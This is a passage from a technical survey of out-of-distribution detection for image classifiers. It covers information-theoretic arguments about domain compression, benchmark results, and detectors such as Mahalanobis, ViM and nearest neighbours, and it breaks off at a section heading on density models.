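The proof uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(a) is the average number of bits needed to specify a. The mutual information I(a; b) is the number of bits that a reveals about b, and it is zero when the two are independent. The premises are:

- **Separate features.** Each image x consists of domain features x_d and class features x_y. The domain label depends only on x_d, and the class label y depends only on x_y.
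- **A single domain.** Every training image has the same domain label.
- **Independence.** The domain features reveal nothing about the class features, so I(x_d; x_y) = 0.
- **Sufficiency.** The activations z are a fixed function of the image and keep everything it reveals about the class.
- **Full compression.** Among all such activations, training finds those that minimise the information bottleneck loss, I(x; z) − βI(z; y).

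The first term of this loss penalises the information z contains about the image, and the second rewards the information z contains about the label, with weight β. According to the theorem, I(x_d; z) = 0, so the activations contain no information about the domain features.

A short version of the argument runs as follows. All sufficient activations reveal the label completely, so I(z; y) equals H(y) for each of them and only the first term of the loss can differ. Because z is a fixed function of the image, that term equals H(z), and it splits into two parts:

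H(z) = I(x_y; z) + I(x_d; z | x_y)

The part I(x_y; z) must be at least H(y), because z determines the label and the label comes from x_y. The other part, I(x_d; z | x_y), is the information z holds about the domain features once the class features are known. An encoder can reduce this part to zero without losing accuracy, so the encoder with the lowest loss does. Since x_d and x_y are independent, I(x_d; z) is then zero too.

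Suppose there are two equally common types of tissue and four equally common shades of stain, unrelated to the type. Recording the type takes one bit, and recording the shade as well takes two more. Both kinds of activations allow perfect classification, but the bottleneck loss is two bits higher for those that also record the shade.

### Which premises real training meets

The single-domain premise can hold approximately if the dataset is narrow enough. But domains are nested, as Yang and colleagues note (cats are mammals, and mammals are animals), and a wider domain has fewer features that all its images share. They put the number of shared features in ImageNet close to zero. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why detectors fail on ImageNet, or why the three-class network confused dogs with cats.

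The independence assumption is harder to accept, because stains colour different parts of a tissue differently. The colours that make an image look like a slide can therefore also help to identify the tissue, and a network that uses these colours to classify has to keep some information about the domain.

Full compression is the premise furthest from practice. Cross-entropy rewards information about the label, but it has no term that penalises other information in z. Any compression has to come from something else, such as weight decay or data augmentation that changes colours and so trains the network to ignore them. Full compression also requires H(z) to fall to its minimum, H(y), where all images of a class have identical activations, as in complete neural collapse. Yang and colleagues accept that training may not compress this far.

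In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) measured how much activations compress in ResNet-50 networks trained on eight single-domain datasets. They calculated the effective rank of the activations, which is roughly how many of the 2,048 possible directions the variance spreads over. On six datasets, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. On five of those six, variation within classes made up at most 7% of the total variance. The activations compressed much less on the other two datasets, with an effective rank about 13 times the number of classes for pictures of garbage and about 62 times for pictures of rocks.

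Even the strongly compressed networks kept some signal for detecting outliers. On the six compressed datasets, outliers had a larger average component outside the class directions than ID images in 28 of 30 runs. The same was true in all ten runs on the other two datasets. The theorem's conclusion is therefore too strong for these networks, although they do show the compression it describes. The same paper proposes using a pretrained teacher network to guide training as a remedy.

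The theorem also doesn't show by itself that OOD detection will fail. Mutual information depends on the distribution of the inputs, which in the proof is the training distribution. The theorem therefore implies that z doesn't vary with, say, the shade of the stain among training slides, but it doesn't determine z for a handwritten digit, whose domain features take values that never occur in training. An encoder could give every slide of one tissue type the same activations and still give the digit very different ones. Predicting failure on digits requires a further assumption, which is plausible but not part of the proof, that an encoder which ignores a feature among its training images will also ignore it elsewhere.

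### What Fano's inequality adds

Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates mutual information to error rates, to deal with partial compression. Suppose a detector has to decide whether each input comes from the training domain, and half of the inputs do. If d is the domain label and e the detector's error rate, the inequality becomes

h(e) ≥ 1 − I(d; z), where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e)

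If the activations hold no information about the domain, a detector's error rate is 50%. If they hold 0.2 bits, any detector's error rate is at least 24%, so a little domain information is not enough for reliable detection.

Applied in reverse, the inequality shows that if a detector has an error rate of 5%, the activations hold at least 0.71 bits about the domain. But a high error rate doesn't show that the information is missing, because the detector may be using it poorly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this. Their experiments put a lower bound on the mutual information but don't measure it or prove that it is zero.

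### A test on eleven narrow datasets

They tested the idea on eleven datasets: butterflies, playing cards, colon tissue, satellite images (EuroSAT), clothing, food, garbage, plant leaves, rocks, kidney tissue and yoga poses. For each of five random splits per dataset, they held out a third of the classes as in-domain outliers and trained on the rest. The out-of-domain outliers were digits, house numbers, textures, scenes, chest X-rays and images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

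Yang and colleagues trained three networks on each dataset. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and a small pretrained DINOv2 transformer with cross-entropy. They trained the third network, another ResNet-50, from scratch with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls the activations of images from the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. The table gives the average FPR95 over ten datasets, with in-domain outliers before the slash and out-of-domain outliers after it. The averages leave out the rocks, which Yang and colleagues treat as an exception.

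| Detector | Cross-entropy, ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy, DINOv2 | Supervised contrastive, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 61.8% / 38.9% | 65.4% / 43.0% | – |
| Energy | 65.3% / 41.4% | 65.0% / 37.3% | – |
| ReAct | 71.9% / 47.7% | 64.2% / 36.4% | – |
| Mahalanobis | 59.9% / 16.2% | 62.5% / 18.5% | 62.3% / 34.7% |
| KNN | 64.4% / 25.8% | 61.9% / 25.4% | 61.5% / 32.9% |
| Domain filter + KNN | 64.3% / 2.5% | 65.2% / 3.2% | 63.8% / 3.2% |

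ReAct caps unusually large activations before computing the logits, and KNN uses the distance to the nearest training activations. The contrastive network has no logits, so the first three detectors don't apply to it.

On average, every detector rejected images from other domains more reliably than images of unseen classes from the same domain, so the networks had evidently kept some information about the domain. But a classifier of satellite images or leaves should hardly ever accept a handwritten digit or a house number, and these error rates are far too high for that. On some datasets, other domains were harder to reject than unseen classes. With the ResNet-50 trained on EuroSAT, MSP accepted 41.3% of images from the held-out satellite classes and 49.8% of images that weren't satellite photographs.

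The best evidence that class training removes usable domain information comes from DINOv2 before and after fine-tuning. KNN accepted only 0.9% of out-of-domain outliers with the original pretrained activations, but 25.4% after fine-tuning on the narrow datasets. Its FPR95 on held-out classes fell from 79.7% to 61.9%. Since the architecture and the detector stayed the same, fine-tuning must have made the network better at telling the classes of one domain apart and worse at recognising images from elsewhere.

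The supervised contrastive network had the same problem, and its out-of-domain results were worse than those of the cross-entropy ResNet-50. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that changing the training loss isn't enough. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. The cross-entropy network started from ImageNet weights and the contrastive one from random weights. Contrastive training also altered colours and turned some images grey, which trains a network to ignore a useful clue to the domain, while cross-entropy training only cropped and flipped the images. The result does show that a contrastive loss doesn't automatically prevent the problem, which is unsurprising when the loss still relies on the same class labels.

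On the colon dataset, the choice of detector mattered a lot. With the cross-entropy ResNet-50, MSP accepted an average of 53.0% of out-of-domain images across the eight outlier sets, while KNN accepted only 13.2%. (MSP accepted 38.2% of digits, but the paper's abstract mistakenly gives the 53% average as the figure for digits.) On textures, MSP accepted 96.1%, slightly worse than random guessing, and KNN accepted 17.8%.

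Fano's inequality turns these averages into rough bounds. If half of the inputs are outliers, the MSP result implies that the activations hold at least 0.13 bits about the domain, and the KNN result implies at least 0.56 bits. Both detectors used the same networks, so the higher bound also applies to the activations MSP depends on. MSP therefore failed on this dataset mostly because information in the activations didn't reach the softmax probabilities.

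The rock dataset also fits the theory poorly, and it shows that compression isn't the only cause of failure on narrow datasets. Its activations were the least compressed in the 2026 measurements, so it should have been one of the easier cases. Yet KNN accepted 61.8% of out-of-domain images there, compared with 13.2% on the heavily compressed colon dataset. This is probably because the rock pictures vary so much, from close-ups of minerals to whole landscapes, that a threshold loose enough to accept 95% of them also accepts many other images.

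### Filtering by domain first

The domain filter in the last row of the table works in two stages. The first uses the activations of a pretrained DINOv2 network, without fine-tuning, to measure the distance from each input to its neighbours among the training images (50 neighbours by default). It flags the input as OOD if that distance exceeds the 99th percentile for the training images. The remaining inputs go to an ordinary detector, which uses the activations of the fine-tuned classifier.

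With the cross-entropy ResNet-50, the filter cut KNN's out-of-domain FPR95 from 25.8% to 2.5%. In-domain FPR95 hardly changed (64.4% to 64.3%), because an unseen class of satellite image is still a satellite image and passes the first stage. Out-of-domain FPR95 improved on every dataset and with all five choices of held-out classes. The Mahalanobis detector on the same network improved less, with out-of-domain FPR95 falling from 16.2% to 11.8%.

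DINOv2 may have seen images like the outliers during pretraining, so Yang and colleagues included chest X-rays, expecting both these and colon slides to be new to it. With colon slides as the training data, detection using the pretrained activations alone missed only 0.1% of the X-rays. On the fine-tuned ResNet-50, ReAct missed 41.0%, but MSP missed only 3.3%.

The filter rejects about 1% of ID inputs by design, and it depends on the training images all coming from one domain. The rock dataset includes a photograph of a marble countertop in a kitchen, and outliers like this push the threshold up. On this dataset, the filter lowered KNN's out-of-domain FPR95 only from 61.8% to 52.5%. Moving the threshold to the 98th percentile reduced the rate to 27.9% but rejected more genuine rocks.

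The filter's success shows that pretrained activations contain domain information that the detectors were not getting from the fine-tuned networks. Yang and colleagues regard it as strong evidence for their theory, but a second network that recognises foreign images would help whatever the reason the first one failed. The result is therefore better evidence for the filter as a practical fix than for the theory. The comparison of DINOv2 before and after fine-tuning supports the theory more directly.

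### Partial overlap in individual features

The overlap between unseen and known classes can also be partial. Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, looked for partial overlap in the activations of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-1K. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct each activation vector from a few features out of a large learned set. Theirs turned the transformer's 768 activations into 7,680 features and kept only the 128 strongest for each image.

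A class's core features are those with the highest average activation on its training images. With the top 5% of features counted as core, different classes had almost no core features in common, apart from a few related classes such as breeds of cat.

Photographs of plants from iNaturalist that the transformer had classified as "plant pot" strongly activated the core features of that class and hardly activated those of "rosehip", an unrelated class. The pattern also held on average across all classes and for several other sets of outliers. But the outliers activated the core features of their predicted class more weakly than genuine members did, and the activation was less concentrated in the few strongest features.

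Some of this overlap is inevitable because the linear layer chooses a class from these same activations, so an image classified as a plant pot must have activations that partly resemble those of plant pots. The autoencoder may also exaggerate the similarity, because it learned its features only from ID images and must use them to represent every outlier. Oh and colleagues did not examine what individual features represent, so it isn't clear whether the misclassified photographs share leaves, pots or something less obvious with the known class.

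The weaker activation is more informative because it means these outliers don't fully coincide with the class they are mistaken for. Oh and colleagues built a detector that compares the relative strengths of an image's core features with the average pattern for its predicted class. Across five outlier datasets, it accepted an average of 41.0% of outliers, compared with 63.8% for MSP on the same network. On the two near-OOD datasets, it still accepted 65.2%.

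## Detectors fitted to activations: Gaussians and nearest neighbours

To use the differences the encoder kept, a detector needs a description of where the training activations lie. Most activation-based detectors either fit a Gaussian, which reduces the activations to a mean and a spread, or store the activations and measure distances to them. Cross-entropy doesn't shape the activations to suit either method, and most of the variants below correct one particular mismatch between the activations and the method.

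### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fitted a Gaussian to each class of a finished network. The basic version has four steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and compute the mean activation vector μ(k) of each class k.
2. Subtract from every training vector the mean of its class, and compute a single covariance matrix Σ from all these differences, so that every class has the same assumed spread.
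3. For a new input with activations z, compute the squared distance to each class mean: d(k) = (z − μ(k))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ(k)).
4. Take the smallest of these distances. The detection score is its negative.

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ scales each direction by how much the training activations vary along it. Suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0), a variance of 4 in the first activation and 0.25 in the second, and no correlation between them. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both two units from the mean. But the first has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2²/4 = 1 and the second has 2²/0.25 = 16, because two units is one standard deviation in the first direction and four in the second. (Papers often call d the Mahalanobis distance, although strictly it is the square.)

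Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian assumption by its connection to softmax. If the classes really are Gaussians with a shared covariance, Bayes' rule makes the probability of class k proportional to its frequency times exp(−d(k)/2). Expanding the distance gives

d(k) = zᵀΣ⁻¹z − 2μ(k)ᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ(k)ᵀΣ⁻¹μ(k)

The term zᵀΣ⁻¹z is the same for every class, so it cancels. The remaining expression is linear in z and has the same form as the network's last layer. Lee and colleagues conclude that the activations of a softmax classifier might also be Gaussian.

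This is a fairly weak argument, because many other distributions lead to the same linear form. Cross-entropy also doesn't constrain the term that cancels, which matters a lot for detection because it grows fastest as an input moves away from all the classes. Lee and colleagues also found that choosing the class with the smallest distance was about as accurate as softmax. That shows the class means are well separated, but classes can have well-separated means without their activations being Gaussian.

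The detector still outperformed MSP. On a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as outliers, the basic version had an AUROC of 93.9% and an FPR95 of 45.5%, compared with 89.9% and 67.5% for MSP. The full method also shifts each input slightly towards its nearest class before scoring it, and combines distances from several layers using weights fitted on validation samples. With both additions, FPR95 fell to 3.6%. Most of the reduction in FPR95 relative to MSP therefore came from the additions. The versions discussed next mostly leave them out and use only the last hidden layer.

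### How irrelevant directions drown a signal

The squared distance sums a term for every direction, including those in which outliers look like inliers. Suppose there are 512 independent directions, as in a ResNet-18, each scaled to a variance of 1 within a class. Suppose also that outliers differ from the class only by a shift of 4 standard deviations in one direction. The squared distance in that direction alone has an AUROC of 0.995.

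Over all 512 directions, the squared distance of an ID input averages 512, with a variance of 2 × 512 = 1,024. For an outlier, the shift adds 4² = 16 to the average and 4 × 16 = 64 to the variance. Both distributions are close to normal, so

AUROC ≈ Φ(16 / √(1,024 + 1,088)) = Φ(0.35) ≈ 0.64

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The encoder has kept a nearly perfect signal, and the detector has buried it under random variation in the other 511 directions.

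Using only 32 directions would raise the AUROC to about 0.88 if they included the right one, but lower it to 0.5 if they didn't. Dropping directions can also lose a signal spread across many of them. If the outliers were shifted by half a standard deviation in all 512 directions, any one direction would give an AUROC of 0.54, while the full distance would give 0.99. The best set of directions therefore depends on how the outliers are shifted.

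Li and colleagues tested this on the four networks from their oracle experiment, two ResNets and two vision transformers. They ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, on the activations of ID images and outliers together. They computed the Mahalanobis distance using the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, and kept whichever number gave the highest AUROC on those outliers. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it almost closed the gap between the Mahalanobis detector and the linear oracle.

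No real detector could make this choice, since it requires the outliers in advance. The choice also failed to transfer on the smaller vision transformer, where the 32 leading components for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that dataset but worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist. Trying four settings on the test data and keeping the best always helps a little, but a gain of 10 points is probably too large to come from that alone. The gain is good evidence that irrelevant directions cause much of the Mahalanobis detector's error on these networks.

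### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, tried to remove irrelevant directions without seeing any outliers. They fit one more Gaussian to all the training activations, ignoring the class labels, and subtract the distance to it:

relative d(k) = d(k) − d(all)

In a direction where the class means coincide, the spread within classes equals the spread of the whole training set. The two distances then contain the same term, which cancels, so only directions that separate the known classes affect the difference between them.

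They simulated two classes in 1,024 dimensions that differ only in the first dimension, where their means are −1 and 1 and the standard deviation is 0.25. The outliers lie around −3 and 3, eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean. The ordinary distance had an AUROC of 83.1%, which matches the formula above, while the relative distance separated the outliers from the two classes perfectly.

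On a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, outliers were farther away than ID images only in the 120 directions with the largest variance. The ordinary distance had an AUROC of 75.0%. Using only the leading directions raised this to at most 79.7%, with 76 directions. The relative distance reached 81.1% without requiring a choice of how many directions to keep, but this was only about one point better than MSP, the simplest output score, which had about 80.1% on the same network.

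The relative distance assumes that outliers differ from known classes in the directions that separate those classes. Suppose cats lie around (2, 0) and dogs around (−2, 0), with a variance of 1 in each direction, and an aeroplane is at (2, 5). Its ordinary squared distance from the cats is 25. The Gaussian fitted to all the animals has a variance of 5 in the first direction and 1 in the second, so the aeroplane's distance from it is 0.8 + 25 = 25.8. The relative distance is 25 − 25.8 = −0.8, the same as for a cat at the class mean, because the subtraction cancels the second direction, the only one in which the aeroplane is unusual.

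The benefit of the relative distance also depends on training. With a vision transformer pretrained but not fine-tuned, it raised the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from 67.2% to 79.9%. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the ordinary distance did slightly better (94.4% compared with 93.1%). Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes variation that doesn't help separate classes. Their explanation fits the compression seen on narrow datasets.

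But longer training doesn't always help. In a network that classifies bacterial DNA, the AUROC of the ordinary distance fell from 66.2% after 50,000 training steps to 53.1% after 500,000, while test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The AUROC of the relative distance rose along with accuracy, reaching 69.0%.

### Uneven activation lengths

Irrelevant directions would be a problem even if the activations were perfectly Gaussian. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examines how far activations are from Gaussian. The Mahalanobis detector accepted 58.2% of the outliers in NINCO on SwinV2-B, a vision transformer, but only 31.3% on a somewhat less accurate vision transformer trained with a recipe called augreg.

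In high dimensions, Gaussian vectors have very similar lengths. With 1,024 independent activations of mean 0 and variance 1, the length is about 32, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The lengths in SwinV2-B varied far more than the fitted Gaussians predicted, both within classes and between them. The spread also differed from class to class, so a single covariance matrix fit many classes poorly. The augreg transformer had little of either problem.

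Activation length then distorted the score, giving inputs with longer activations larger distances whether they were ID or OOD. Müller and Hein trace this to differences in average activation length between classes. A short vector can't be very far from a class whose mean is also short, whichever way the vector points. The energy score tends to do the opposite, since shorter activations usually produce smaller logits, which make an input look less familiar.

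Mahalanobis++ modifies the ordinary Mahalanobis detector by dividing every activation vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. On SwinV2-B, this reduced FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. It also helped with simple synthetic images, such as a single flat colour, which tend to produce short activation vectors. The ordinary detector accepted more than 10% of the images in 10 of 17 such tests, while the normalised version did so in none.

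Normalisation made the distributions closer to Gaussian, though not exactly Gaussian, and it discards any information the length carries about an input. It improved results on 41 of 44 ImageNet models. Two of the exceptions were augreg transformers, whose lengths were already well behaved, and the third was a ResNet-50. The largest improvement was on another ResNet-50, trained with a supervised contrastive loss, where FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%.

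### A separate Gaussian for each class

Giving each class its own covariance matrix corrects for unequal spreads more directly. Suppose two equally common classes have variances of 1 and 9 in some direction, which gives a shared variance of 5. An input four units from a class mean in that direction has a squared distance of 3.2 under the shared variance, whichever class it is near. With separate variances, the squared distance is 16 for the narrow class and 1.8 for the wide one.

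*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) fits such Gaussians after training and adds up their densities, weighted by how common each class is:

q(z) = sum over k of π(k) N(z; μ(k), Σ(k))

Here π(k) is the share of training images in class k, and N is the Gaussian density. A low q(z) marks the input as OOD. The next section discusses whether density is the right quantity to measure.

The method still assumes that each class is Gaussian, and it needs many more examples than a shared covariance does. A covariance matrix for 512 activations has 131,328 distinct entries. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, too few to make the matrix invertible, so the density is undefined without some correction. Müller and Hein note that attempts to use Gaussian mixtures as post-hoc detectors on ImageNet have so far failed.

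*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* also changes the training, because even a good density estimate can't recover differences that the encoder discarded. It uses a network with residual connections, where each block adds a correction g(x) to its input x. It also applies spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. If g changes by at most c times the change in x, with c below 1, the distance between two outputs is between 1 − c and 1 + c times the distance between the inputs, so the block can't map two different inputs to the same output. According to *probly* (2026), this makes the whole encoder approximately bi-Lipschitz, meaning that distances between activations stay within fixed multiples of distances between inputs.

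The guarantee weakens quickly as blocks are added. With c = 0.5, ten blocks could shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size. Some implementations also set the limit too high for the argument to apply. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which fits the same kind of Gaussians to intermediate layers, sets it at 3. Such a limit may still help in practice, but it doesn't guarantee that an unfamiliar image stays far from the known classes.

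### ViM and the residual subspace

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combine the activations with the logits. They assume that ID activations lie close to a flat subspace of fewer dimensions, and that outliers often leave it. The method works as follows:

1. Move the origin of activation space so that the biases of the last layer disappear.
2. Find the directions in which the training activations are largest. Together these span the principal subspace.
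3. For each input, compute the residual r(x), the length of the part of its activations outside that subspace.
4. Multiply r(x) by a constant α, chosen so that the result is on average as large as the largest logit on the training images.
5. Treat αr(x) as the logit of an extra "unknown" class, and use its softmax probability to flag outliers.

This ranks inputs in the same order as

S(x) − αr(x)

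where S(x) is the energy score. Suppose the largest logit averages 10 on the training images and the residual averages 2, so that α = 5. A familiar image with an energy score of 10 and a residual of 2 gets 0. An outlier with the same energy score and a residual of 4 gets −10, so the detector can flag it even though energy alone could not.

The residual can pick up changes in directions that the last layer ignores, but it doesn't depend on class. An outlier halfway between two known classes has no residual if it lies inside the principal subspace. Wang and colleagues say this is why residuals alone do worse on iNaturalist, where detection depends on subtle differences between similar classes. The energy score can partly make up for this weakness.

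On BiT, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet-1K, ViM had an average AUROC of 90.9% over four outlier datasets, compared with 86.6% for the best earlier method. But Li and colleagues found that neither ViM nor the relative distance solves the problem of irrelevant directions. Both choose directions using ID data alone, and an outlier may or may not differ from the training images in the directions where those images hardly vary.

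### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour detector (KNN) makes no assumptions about the shape of the classes. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale all activation vectors to length 1 and store those of the training images. For a new input, they measure the distance from its scaled vector to the k-th nearest stored vector, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. The score is the negative of that distance. Even if a class forms a curve or several separate clusters, an input near any part of it counts as familiar.

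Sun and colleagues motivate the method with a statistical test that rejected the Gaussian assumption for every class. This is weak evidence on its own, because with thousands of examples such a test rejects the assumption even when the departures from it are small and would hardly affect detection. The heavy tails and uneven spreads that Müller and Hein measured are a better reason to doubt the assumption.

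KNN still assumes that ordinary distance between activations is meaningful. It doesn't rescale the directions, so those with large variance affect the distance most, whether or not they help to detect outliers. It also discards each activation vector's length. Sun and colleagues found this necessary because, without this step, nearest-neighbour distance worked poorly on a standard classifier.

They compared KNN with the Mahalanobis distance on the same ResNet-18, trained with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10. KNN had a lower average FPR95 over five outlier datasets, 29.2% compared with 37.9%, but the Mahalanobis detector did better on three of the five. It accepted only 9.2% of house numbers, compared with 28.0% for KNN, but 83.5% of the scenes in Places365, compared with 47.8% for KNN. KNN's average is therefore lower mostly because its worst results are less bad, and a different choice of test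 sets could have reversed the order.

### Earlier layers and pooling

The detectors described so far can't recover information lost before the last hidden layer. Average pooling loses some of this information by reducing each channel's map of responses across the picture to one number. In a channel with nine positions, a response of 9 in one position and 0 elsewhere has an average of 1, and so does a response of 1 everywhere. The maximum (9 and 1) and the standard deviation (2.8 and 0) both distinguish the two maps.

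*DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) therefore either replaces each channel's average with its maximum or adds a multiple of its standard deviation to the average. The new vector can be used in KNN, or passed through the existing last layer to compute the energy score. On Swin-B, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, adding the standard deviation cut KNN's average FPR95 from 69.1% to 37.2%, while using the maximum cut it only to 66.7%. This is strong evidence that pooling had removed useful information from that network, although the comparison doesn't include a Mahalanobis detector.

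Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Fusion*, use several layers, including earlier ones. At each layer, they average each class's normalised activations to get a prototype for that class. An input's score is its highest cosine similarity to any prototype at each layer, averaged across layers. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this method had an average AUROC of 95.0%, compared with 92.7% for the next best method and 86.6% for a Mahalanobis detector. On ImageNet, it came first with a ResNet-50 but second with RegNet, another convolutional network, where it was 3.5 points behind ReAct.

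Earlier layers may retain details that the classifier later drops, but they also respond more to colour, texture and image quality. A detector that uses these layers may therefore flag an image of a known class because it was taken with a different camera. Medical images are a good test of this.

### Medical images

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 post-hoc detectors on three medical benchmarks. The classifiers identify dividing cells in stained tissue (MIDOG), instruments in gallbladder surgery (PhaKIR), and signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans (OASIS-3). The near-OOD images include other types of cancer, instruments from other operations, and brains with strokes or tumours. The table gives the near-OOD AUROC.

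| Detector | Tissue | Surgery | Brain scans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 91.8% | 97.1% | 99.5% | 96.1% |
| ViM | 62.7% | 81.1% | 98.4% | 80.7% |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 63.2% | 76.5% | 96.2% | 78.6% |
| KNN | 61.6% | 55.4% | 97.7% | 71.6% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 52.2% | 67.7% | 71.7% | 63.9% |
| MSP | 55.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% | 53.2% |
| Energy | 56.9% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 48.8% |

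On average, the detectors that use activations did much better than those that use only outputs. Outputs can fail badly because a classifier may be more confident on unfamiliar pictures than on familiar ones. When the surgery classifier labelled something as a grasper, its mean confidence was 79% for familiar pictures and 94% for instruments from a robotic operation on pigs.

The multi-layer detector's lead is much less impressive than it looks. This is the full version from Lee and colleagues, which uses example outliers to fit its layer weights, and here those examples came from the same datasets as the test outliers. Gutbrod and colleagues also call its results potentially misleading because it separated tissue from a different species, scanner and institution almost perfectly, but did much worse on a different cell type from the same scanner and institution. It was evidently detecting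 the change of image source more than the new class.

The same caution applies to the brain scans. The single-layer Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 96.3% for scans of the known classes from another machine or imaging mode, almost the same as for near-OOD images. Gutbrod and colleagues reasonably argue that hospitals need to know about such changes too, but the similar scores make the near-OOD result weak evidence that the detector recognises new diseases. The relative distance had an AUROC of only 58.0% on these changed scans, as would be expected if a change of scanner mainly affects the directions shared by both classes, which this score cancels.

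Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical activations form tighter groups because the images vary less and there are fewer classes. Having few classes probably also makes the output scores worse directly. The brain-scan classifier has two classes, so its softmax output depends on a single direction in activation space.

### Natural images

On ImageNet-1K, Gutbrod and colleagues found the opposite. Output scores generally outperformed scores that use activations. But the ranking on ImageNet-1K depends heavily on the network. The next table gives FPR95 averaged over five outlier datasets, for three of the 44 ImageNet models that Müller and Hein tested and for all 44.

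| Detector | SwinV2-B | ViT-B, augreg | ResNet-50 | All 44 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 43.4% | 46.5% | 72.0% | 52.7% |
| Energy | 35.5% | 33.7% | 95.9% | 53.0% |
| KNN | 40.0% | 54.3% | 67.8% | 48.9% |
| ViM | 35.7% | 26.9% | 53.1% | 41.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 41.6% | 25.7% | 49.5% | 42.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 36.9% | 30.8% | 62.5% | 41.8% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 26.7% | 28.3% | 52.0% | 34.9% |

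Mahalanobis++ is the best default in these tests, but it still accepts about a third of the outliers on average. The choice of network can matter more than the choice of detector. In Müller and Hein's CIFAR-100 tests on a ResNet-18, FPR95 was 80.6% with MSP and 72.9% with Mahalanobis++. With Mahalanobis++ on a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, it was 18.6%.

Architecture doesn't determine how the detectors rank either. Hassan and colleagues got their best ResNet-50 results from a variant of the energy score, but on the ResNet-50 in the table, the energy score accepted nearly every outlier. The two tests used different outlier datasets, which could explain the reversal, but Krumpl and colleagues' results suggest that the training recipe could also cause one.

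## Why a better density model can detect worse

A Gaussian fitted to the training activations estimates their density, and a large distance to the nearest neighbours also indicates a low density. A more accurate estimate of this density doesn't always improve outlier detection, because the best possible detector depends on the ratio of the training density to the outlier density, and the training data provide only the first.

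### The density and the ratio

Let p(x) be the density of ID inputs and q(x) the density of OOD inputs. Their ratio is

r(x) = q(x) / p(x)

By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, flagging the inputs with the highest r catches the most outliers at any given rate of false alarms, so no other score has a higher AUROC. If a share α of all inputs is OOD, the probability that an input is OOD is αq / [αq + (1 − α)p], by Bayes' rule. This probability always rises with r, so α doesn't affect the ranking.

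A density detector ranks inputs by p(x) alone. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that this is optimal if the outlier density q is constant wherever ID inputs occur, because r is then proportional to 1/p. For other outlier distributions, ranking by p can differ from ranking by r.

Li and colleagues give an example with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If the training pictures are half dogs and half cats, an average cat breed is 100 times as common as an average dog breed. A model that captures these frequencies will give dogs much higher outlier scores than cats, and this difference doesn't help it detect aeroplanes.

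### What a change of coordinates does

Density also depends on how the inputs are recorded. If an invertible function f replaces x by f(x), the density becomes

p(x) / |f′(x)|

In several dimensions, the factor by which f stretches volume near x (the absolute Jacobian determinant) replaces the derivative. Stretching a region spreads the same probability over more space, which lowers the density there.

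Suppose the ID data are square tiles, and the density of their side lengths is 0.2 at 1 cm and 0.3 at 4 cm. Recording the area x² instead of the side x divides these densities by 2x, which gives 0.1 and 0.0375, so the larger tile now has the lower density. If the density of foreign tiles is 0.1 at both side lengths, it becomes 0.05 and 0.0125. The ratio r is still 0.5 for the small tile and 0.33 for the large one, because p and q are both divided by 2x.

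Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that an invertible change of coordinates can give the inputs almost any chosen densities, including the same density everywhere. In two or more dimensions, such a change can swap the densities of a chosen inlier and outlier without altering the overall distribution. They argue that whether an object is an anomaly shouldn't depend on the coordinates used to describe it, so density can't define an anomaly.

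Ordinary coordinates can also mislead a detector. In one of Le Lan and Dinh's examples, nearly all pixels are almost black and spread over a volume of 1,000 in colour space. About one in a thousand is white, and the white pixels occupy a volume of 1, so both groups have a density of about 0.001. A rare dark grey has a density of 0.0001. A density threshold therefore flags the dark grey before the white, although most people would pick out the white pixels as unusual.

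A density detector can therefore be seen as a ratio detector that assumes outliers are uniformly distributed in the coordinates it uses. When the detector's inputs are activations, the encoder determines those coordinates, so density detectors could work well with one training objective and badly with another, even if both objectives preserved the same information about every picture.

### A wrong model that beats the true one

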